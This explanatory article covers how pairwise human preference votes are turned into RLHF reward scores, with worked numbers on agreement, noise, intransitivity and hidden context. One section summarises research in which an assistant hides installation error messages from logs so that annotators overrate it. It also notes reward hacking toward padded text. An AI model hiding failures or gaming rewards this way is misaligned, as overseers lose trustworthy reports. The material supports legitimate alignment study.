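# Which qualities of an answer pairwise human preferences can encode

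## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward score

Developers of AI chat systems start from a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Such a model can write fluently and still invent facts or ignore the instruction. Nobody has a formula for scoring how good an answer is, so developers ask people. An annotator, who may be a paid rater, an expert or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The record of that choice is called a pairwise comparison. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any new answer a numerical score. They then use the score to choose between answers or to train the language model itself. Training the language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

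A developer who trains on that score usually wants answers that are not only popular but also true, soundly argued, honest, safe and useful to the person who asked. Whether preference data can encode those qualities depends on what happens at each step between the pair of answers and the score.

### From a prompt to a vote

Much later work followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors and gathered some 33,000 prompts for the reward model, mostly requests that customers had sent to its earlier models. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking saves labour because a single ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

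Newer collections are larger and use a finer scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 pairs. The prompts came from public logs of chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web to check a claim but could not ask a chatbot.

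*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference record from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was the position at the model's last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person chose the second answer. It has the right name, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

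### From votes to a score

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that produces word probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. At the start that number means nothing. It acquires a meaning through an assumption about how scores relate to votes, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

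P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Only the difference matters, so a single score has no absolute meaning. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

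Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded votes. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. A vote that the model gave a lower probability also changes the scores more. A vote for A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, while a vote for B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, the gradients from their votes cancel when the gap is about 1, and the scores stop changing.

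So for every quality on the list, the score gap measures how lopsided the vote was, on a logarithmic scale, and not how much was at stake. If 95% of annotators prefer the tidier of two layouts, the fitted gap is about 2.9. If only 60% prefer an answer without a dangerous error to one with it, because many readers overlook the error, the gap is about 0.4.

### From a score to different answers

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one without changing the language model. Developers can also use rejection sampling, which trains the model further on the top-scoring answers. In RLHF proper, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A variant called direct preference optimisation fits the language model directly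 to the votes, without a separate reward model, but makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

Left unchecked, reinforcement learning tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the average score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities over answers have moved from the old ones. The solution has a simple form:

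new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

Suppose the starting model wrote the two answers from before, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, equally often. With τ at 1, the trained model writes A 73% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred it. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) set τ, the penalty coefficient, to 0.05 in most of its training runs. At that setting, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(20), making A about 485 million times as likely as B. Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum, and the scale of the scores varies between reward models. Still, training can make the model write A rather than B almost every time, even though more than a quarter of annotators did not prefer A. Best-of-N also exaggerates preferences, because it always returns the answer with the higher score, however small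 the margin.

### Five qualities and what each depends on

The qualities that developers want differ in where one would have to look to check them.

- Factual accuracy depends on the world: a statement is accurate if it matches the facts.
- Logical validity depends on the steps of an argument, and on whether each conclusion follows from what precedes it.
- Honesty depends on what the speaker believes. An honest speaker asserts only what it takes to be true.
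- Safety depends on the consequences of an answer and on norms about which consequences are acceptable.
- Usefulness depends on what the user achieves with the answer.

"Jacob Zuma" was an accurate answer to the PRISM question until February 2018, and then it stopped being one without a letter changing.

Accuracy and validity are separate qualities, as a test item from Malik and colleagues shows. It asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. (The triangle is acute, since every angle is below 90°.) One wrong answer states that a triangle with an angle over 90° is obtuse, claims that 80° is more than 90°, and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. This reasoning is valid, but it relies on a false premise. Another wrong answer correctly notes that 80° is the largest angle and concludes from this that the triangle is obtuse, which doesn't follow. A vote against either answer would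 look the same in the data.

Honesty is even harder to measure, because it requires comparing what a model asserts with what it "believes". A speaker can be honest but wrong, or can say something true while believing it false. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not infer the beliefs of a black-box model, so they measured truthfulness instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed honesty tests also measure accuracy. When they measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

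To judge safety, OpenAI's contractors at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic sentences, for example, harm a chatbot's users but help an engineer who is building a toxicity filter. Safety judgments also depend on norms. In the safety portion of *RewardBench 2*, the correct response to a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal. Someone more permissive about the risks adults may take could disagree with that without disputing any facts. Usefulness is also hard to judge, because the annotator is seldom the person who asked. The contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone.

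Logical validity depends almost entirely on the two texts that an annotator compares, but the other four qualities depend on something outside them.

### Three meanings of "encode"

The claim that preferences encode a quality such as accuracy can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that more accurate answers win more often because they are more accurate. It can mean that correcting an error in an answer raises the score the reward model gives it. Or it can mean that a language model that has learned to raise its score gives more accurate answers.

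Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining many votes recovers the signal from the noise. They accept that this is plausible when one answer is clearly better, but doubt it for value-laden questions, where people often make up a view on the spot.

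Agreement between annotators gives a rough check on the preference data. Two annotators choosing at random would agree on half the pairs. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Earlier work on summaries found 73% agreement among researchers.

Four years later the figures look similar, although the answers have become far longer and better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Their kappa, a statistic that sets chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, was 0.428. Agreement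 was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

Crowd workers do worse. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 workers re-judged 1,000 pairs from a well-known dataset of helpfulness comparisons, and their votes matched the original labels 59% of the time. People do not always agree with themselves either. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw the same pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true rates could easily be ten points away, but we would expect this pattern if weak preferences are partly noise.

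Some published figures are much higher but need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, using a weighted version that penalizes small differences on the scale less than large ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely.

A model trained on preference labels can match the majority vote more often than the experts agree with each other, so the 71.4% agreement rate that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound is too pessimistic in general. The bound would be right if the experts were certain about some pairs and guessed at random on the rest. But if they all shared one ordering and each erred about 17% of the time, they would show the same 71.4% agreement, while a model that had learned the ordering would match the majority vote on about 92% of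 pairs. Averaging can remove random errors in individual votes but not mistakes that annotators share, and agreement rates don't reveal those shared mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable, so consistency doesn't prove that annotators are judging the intended quality.

It is easier to measure whether the reward model has learned from the votes. Developers hold back some comparisons and count how often the model gives the winner the higher score. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of votes from annotators whose other votes they had trained on, and 69.6% from annotators who were new to them. *DualEval* (2026) reports results on prompts from a public voting site, with ties left out. A proprietary reward model matched 74.2% of votes on general prompts and 87.5% on mathematics, while a public one matched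 59.6% and 70.8%. These figures don't show which features of the answers produced the matches. A reward model can also respond to a quality that it did not learn from the votes. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from different starting models, and found that scores on mathematics depended overwhelmingly on the starting model.

A reward model's test accuracy predicts its usefulness in reinforcement learning less reliably than its ability to pick good answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on prompts with one right answer and three wrong ones, then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks. Test accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. It predicted much less when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Most of the decent ones led to similar results whatever their test score. Some of the top scorers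 did badly, mainly because they and the language model being trained started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Liu and colleagues explain that a good fit to the votes offers little protection here because it holds on average, over answers like those the annotators saw. Training then moves the language model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons and answers that the reward model overrates. The result is typically repetitive, padded or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike. With best-of-N, the same risk increases as N grows, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with a mistakenly high score.

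## What a set of comparisons can reveal

Even perfectly informed and careful annotators would leave some information about the answers unrecorded. They can vote only on differences between the paired answers, and the Bradley-Terry model then reduces their votes to one number per answer.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between paired answers, so that votes could show whether people like it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer people chose. If both answers to every medical question in a dataset gave the correct dose, a reward model couldn't learn from the votes to prefer correct doses, however much the annotators cared about them.

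The researchers look for both without drawing up a list of features in advance. Their method has three steps.

1. An existing model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a few features, on average 4 out of a possible 32.
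2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its labels don't track the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

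Only the third step uses the votes, so a developer can find out what a dataset can measure before paying annotators.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Averaged over five of them, the readable features predicted votes with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same votes. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing gives 0.5.) On average, the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They captured 93% of it on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. In a sample of 5,000 choices that people had explained in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active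 features, compared with 33% for four features picked at random.

What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its developers produced the answers. Annotators for PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's developers had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differ in substance, such as whether they bring up social justice. The preferences people express also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

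These results show little about whether people prefer accurate answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those votes and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. The method could therefore miss a preference for correct answers. The researchers suggest that correctness may account for part of the reward model's lead over the readable features.

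### Qualities that go together

A feature can predict votes without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, irrelevance seemed a likelier explanation than hostility to the environment. For example, one user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to score answers lower for emphasising sustainability, even when the user has asked about it.

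The same thing can happen with accuracy. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and the accurate answer is longer in 90 pairs and shorter in 10. People who always pick the longer answer will pick the accurate one 90% of the time. A developer who compared their votes with gold labels, meaning independent judgements of correctness, would see what looks like a strong preference for accuracy. The developer could tell the two preferences apart only by looking at the other 10 pairs, which people who want accuracy would all get right and people who want length would all get wrong.

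Real votes are noisy, and a few pairs can strongly affect the estimated weights of accuracy and length. Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 10. Let a be the weight people give to accuracy and b the weight they give to length, both measured in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry score gaps. In the 90 pairs, both qualities favour the same answer, so the votes depend only on a + b. In the other 10, they favour different answers, so the votes depend on a − b. If the accurate answer wins 81 of the 90, a + b = log(81/9), or about 2.2. If it also wins 7 of the 10, a − b is about 0.85, which makes a about 1.5 and b about 0.7, so accuracy counts more than twice as much as length. If it wins only 3 of the 10, the two weights swap, so four votes out of 100 decide which quality people seem to care about more. If the accurate answer were the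 longer one in all 100 pairs, no number of votes could separate the two weights.

A regression like the one in Movva and colleagues' third step can use such exceptions if someone has included the right cue. A reward model is not given these cues, but it can also fit the exceptions by memorising them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested for this on PRISM and Community Alignment in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it 5 times. They then compared the probability that the models gave to the actual winner with and without the pair in the training data. If the models predict a vote well only after training on that pair, they have memorised it.

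The reward models had much the same problem with length as in the worked example. They tended to predict votes for longer or more complex answers without having been trained on those pairs, but they had to memorise votes for simpler answers. In the example, a model would memorise the 10 exceptions individually and still reward length in new answers.

The reward models also learned patterns that came from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM they learned to favour certain language models, roughly the ones that people favoured too, apparently by their style. Their predictions on unseen pairs were much worse when a less popular model had written the winning answer. They couldn't do this in Community Alignment, where one language model wrote every answer, but there they memorised the votes of annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators had joined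 in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the memorisation to the recruitment wave because they found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics. But schooling and recruitment wave almost coincide, so the data can hardly separate these two features either.

Their findings are associations. The features they examined explained between a third and just under two-thirds of the variation in the reward models' behaviour, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. A smaller repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions. If the findings are right, the usual test on held-back comparisons overstates how good a reward model is, because comparisons from the same dataset contain the same shortcuts. The researchers recommend holding back all the answers from some language models, or all the votes from some groups of users.

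### What one score per answer can represent

More data would reduce some of these problems. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which limits would remain with unlimited votes. The data would determine the probability that one answer beats another for each prompt and each pair of answers that people compared. Learning anything about the other pairs would require an assumption that links them to the compared ones.

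Bradley-Terry scores supply that link, at a price. The log-odds that A beats B equal r(A) − r(B), and score differences add up along a chain, so the odds must multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores can represent the votes exactly when their odds have this structure. One way to guarantee it is to draw the winning and losing answers for each prompt independently of each other, for instance from a "good" and a "bad" generator. The score then has a simple meaning:

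score of an answer = log(its frequency among winners / its frequency among losers)

Developers break this independence when they create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be the wrong model for such pairs.

People's votes need not obey the rule either. Imagine three equally large groups of annotators who rank three answers from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then returns the scores whose predictions are closest to the votes, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If people compare all three pairs equally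 often, the scores come out equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair. If people with the same preferences compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. The model then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer C.

More votes don't remove this kind of error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues fitted the model to votes that obeyed the rule and to votes that broke it. With about 131,000 comparisons, its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the votes obeyed the rule and 6.6 when they broke it.

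The choice of pairs matters on real data as well. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. A separate reward model supplied the labels. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, and Reddit comments gave 78%. HH-RLHF and another dataset that concentrates on safety gave 74% and 75%. The comparisons in those two datasets covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test.

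The multiplication rule follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether human votes follow the rule, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where each language model has one Bradley-Terry score. They suspected that the rule would fail for closely related models. People comparing two near-copies look at the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than its general popularity implies.

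Direct comparisons between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, excluding ties, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Overall, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from one laboratory. Even the largest multiplier only raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%, and allowing for all three hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. A smaller set of votes from a year later showed effects in the same direction.

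Arena visitors see only two answers at a time, so their votes can test the multiplication rule but not the axiom itself. To test the axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had language-model judges choose among three answers. When a near-copy of one answer was added, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, contrary to the axiom. The effect was small, however, and the average effect within individual prompts was too weak to establish.

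It is also unclear whether any of this applies to reward models, which score a single answer to a single prompt rather than a language model's overall record. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that it does, and they found mixed evidence in an older dataset of summaries. If it does apply, a factual error will produce a more lopsided vote when it is the only difference between two answers than when the answers also differ in many other ways. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't match both votes.

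### No zero point

Since only score differences matter, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. A fitted reward model still gives each answer a specific score, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't test whether the overall level of those scores is right. Comparing two excellent answers can therefore produce the same data as comparing two dangerous ones.

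*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a common way of collecting pairs, in which the winner is the best of N answers that a model wrote. If N is 4 and the loser is a separate random answer from the same model, an answer that is better than a fraction F of the model's output is 4 × F³ times as frequent among winners as among losers. Pukdee and colleagues' formula then gives that answer a score of 3 × log F plus a constant. An answer at the 90th percentile therefore scores about 1.8 above the median answer, whether the model's answers are all good or all bad.

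Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. This does no direct harm in RLHF, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out of the trained model's probabilities. It does matter when a developer wants to know whether to show the user any of the answers. Best-of-N sampling always returns an answer, even when none is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable answers it let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

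Rho and Lee's remedy is to let annotators reject every answer. They fix the score of rejection at zero, which gives

P(annotator chooses A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose annotators can reject both answers as well as choose one. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, they choose A 67% of the time, choose B 24% of the time and reject both 9% of the time. If the scores are −2 and −3, they reject both 84% of the time. In both cases, 73% of those who choose an answer pick A, which is all an ordinary comparison would show. With the option to reject both, a positive score means that people prefer the answer to nothing. In an experiment with film reviews, a system that used zero as its threshold for withholding answers cut the number of unacceptable ones by 70%.

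People often use a "both are bad" or tie option when they have one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that on a public voting site 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. A forced choice would have hidden what more than a third of the votes recorded. Developers don't always keep this information. Rho and Lee note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs with no valid answer, but its creators used it only to discard those pairs. Even when developers keep the information, the line between acceptable and bad is the voters' own standard, which can be wrong and can change. The share of "both are bad" votes rose during the 2026 study, and the paper attributes to voters the part of the rise that changes in the prompts, models and interface don't explain.

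### Votes from people who want different things

So far the score has stood for one set of preferences, but the votes usually come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, the developer of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families.

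Suppose 80% of the users are well off, and mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point less useful to each of them because it wastes their time. The other 20% gain 50 points each. On average, mentioning the grant adds 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points per user. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the answer that mentions the grant gets a fitted score about 1.4 lower than the answer that doesn't. RLHF will then train the chatbot to leave the grant out.

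Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes on all pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one drawn at random. This voting rule favours what many people find acceptable over what a few people badly need. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone. That ranking matches the Borda ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The two can differ when a quality matters a great deal in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest, as a safety warning might.

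The Borda result is a limiting case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real datasets are sparse and reward models have to generalise across prompts, which obscures the rule. Noise can add some information about intensity to the votes if people with weak preferences vote more erratically than people with strong ones. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to bound how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best average value. The shortfall can't be large when votes are only loosely tied to what people value, but the guarantee weakens as people vote more consistently.

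The problem can arise even when people don't disagree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that it also occurs with a single flawless judge if the model has to apply one strategy to questions it can't tell apart. The following numbers fit the paper's example.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
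| Careful | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The careful strategy is the best overall, but the direct one beats it on two of the three questions and has the highest Borda count. If the careful strategy earned 1 point on each question instead of 9, it would be the worst of the three, but every comparison would come out the same, so we can't tell from the votes which situation we are in. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting model and any way of training on comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls well short of what it could have achieved. The possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies, though this is a worst case and not a forecast. They expect the problem to affect reasoning most, because an annotator may prefer a clean solution to one that stops to check itself, even though the habit of checking prevents serious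 errors on other questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured hidden context in real data. In half of the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which instruction the annotator was following. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both.

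They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The ranges were wider when the two halves were mixed, so the conflict could be detected without anyone labelling it. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers had to decide how cautious to be, since the votes could show only that the two aims conflicted.

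## What annotators can check and what expertise adds

The limits described so far apply even to perfectly informed annotators. Real annotators often can't tell whether an answer has a given quality, so they vote on what they can see, and those votes can train a reward model to favor the opposite of what the developer wanted.

### How much checking is enough

Take a pair in which one answer is accurate and the other contains a factual error. Suppose an annotator checks the facts with probability c and then picks the accurate answer. Otherwise the annotator follows cues, such as length or an assertive tone, which favour the accurate answer with probability q. Then

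P(accurate answer wins) = c + (1 − c) × q

If q is above 1/2, the accurate answer wins on average even if nobody checks anything. If q is below 1/2, it wins on average only when

c > (1/2 − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose the answer with the error is longer and sounds more assured, so that q is 0.35. Then c has to exceed about 0.23 for the accurate answer to get most of the votes. If annotators check only 15% of the time, it gets about 45%, and collecting more votes makes a majority less likely to pick it. A majority of three annotators picks it 42% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 14% of the time. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap is about 0.21 in favour of the error. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the RLHF formula would turn this small gap into a roughly 68-fold increase in the odds of writing the error.

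An average over many pairs can hide a preference for errors on the hard ones. Suppose annotators check 90% of the time on easy pairs and 10% of the time on hard ones, with q still at 0.35. The accurate answer wins 93.5% of votes on the easy pairs and 41.5% on the hard ones. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the accurate answer wins 67.5% of votes overall, the same as if annotators checked half the time on every pair. Despite this overall preference for accuracy, a reward model that can tell the two kinds of question apart, perhaps by their topic, could learn to favour errors on the hard ones.

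### Evidence that never reaches the screen

Sometimes c is zero however hard the annotator tries. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when annotators see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software for a user and can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log. The annotator compares logs, and very different outcomes can produce the same log.

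The theory assumes that annotators care about the real outcome and estimate it from what they see:

judged value of a log = sum over possible outcomes of (belief in the outcome × value of the outcome)

Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The annotator values a log with an error message at 0. If the annotator thinks 80% of clean logs come from working installations, they value a clean log at 0.8. An assistant that hides its errors therefore gets 0.8 for each failure instead of 0. A reward model fitted to these votes learns the annotator's valuation, because the votes contain no other information about the outcome.

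Even a careful annotator could make this mistake, because the 80% estimate may have been correct for earlier versions of the assistant and become wrong when training made hiding more common. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if annotators knew exactly how the current model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

They also prove a general result for cases where each outcome always looks the same on screen and the number of votes is unlimited. If the model that RLHF produces falls short of the best possible one, it has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which people overestimate the model's results more than they would overestimate the best model's. The second is overjustification, in which the model loses real value by making its good work more visible, for instance by cluttering a log with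 detail. Neither definition requires intent.

If the developer knows what annotators believe, it is sometimes possible to work back from judged values to real ones. In the example, the votes on clean logs reveal only that

0.8 × value of a working installation + 0.2 × value of a hidden failure = 0.8

That is one equation with two unknowns. Lang and colleagues show that comparisons with other logs supply the missing equation in some settings, but in other realistic settings the ambiguity remains even with unlimited votes. The method also needs an accurate description of the annotators' beliefs, which developers rarely have.

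### What experts notice

An expert can help when the evidence is on the screen but most people couldn't interpret it. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a public site where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two answers with citations. The site has gathered more than 20,000 votes. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

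These researchers seem to have checked whether citations supported the text. In a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for features of the answers, supporting citations had a weight of +0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a weight of −0.154. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, the weights were +0.29 for supporting citations and +0.27 for irrelevant ones, so an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Length also mattered less to the researchers, with a weight of 0.141 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena.

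This is suggestive, but expertise isn't the only difference between the two sites. Their questions and answers also differed, and SciArena removed bold text and bullet points before anyone voted. An AI model classified SciArena's citations as supporting or not. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 9% of the rest wrong.

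To compare experts and crowd workers on the same items, we have to use ratings instead of preference votes. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had both groups rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another replies. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowd workers. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures.

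Experts and crowd workers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was kind at all. In one of the study's four datasets, in 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other speaker's feelings or showed understanding. Each conversation typically had three crowd workers, so the rate for a single worker would be lower, but no expert contradicted another in this way. Experts objected that one such reply, which began "Yea, we all wish things were different", treated a personal trouble as something everyone goes through.

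An hour of training didn't bring crowd workers up to the experts' level, and neither did averaging their ratings. But it isn't clear that the experts were right about what helps. In another dataset, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves, and the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine measures. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support seekers may simply both have rated generously. These are all ratings of human replies, so they don't show how often a crowd would vote for a dismissive AI answer.

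Crowds do well when ordinary readers already know enough to judge the material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist relabelled 120 items from a study of German hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the items, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

How a project decides who is an expert also matters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had registered as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for a local group of students with relevant training. The paper suggests that the recruitment site may never have made clear that "English language" meant linguistics. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that academic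 degrees, another rough measure, determined which workers counted as experts for the preference dataset MultiPref.

### What experts still can't settle

Physicians have the knowledge to judge medical answers, but they still disagree. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations from OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people marking that share at random would disagree 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed well above chance but far from completely.

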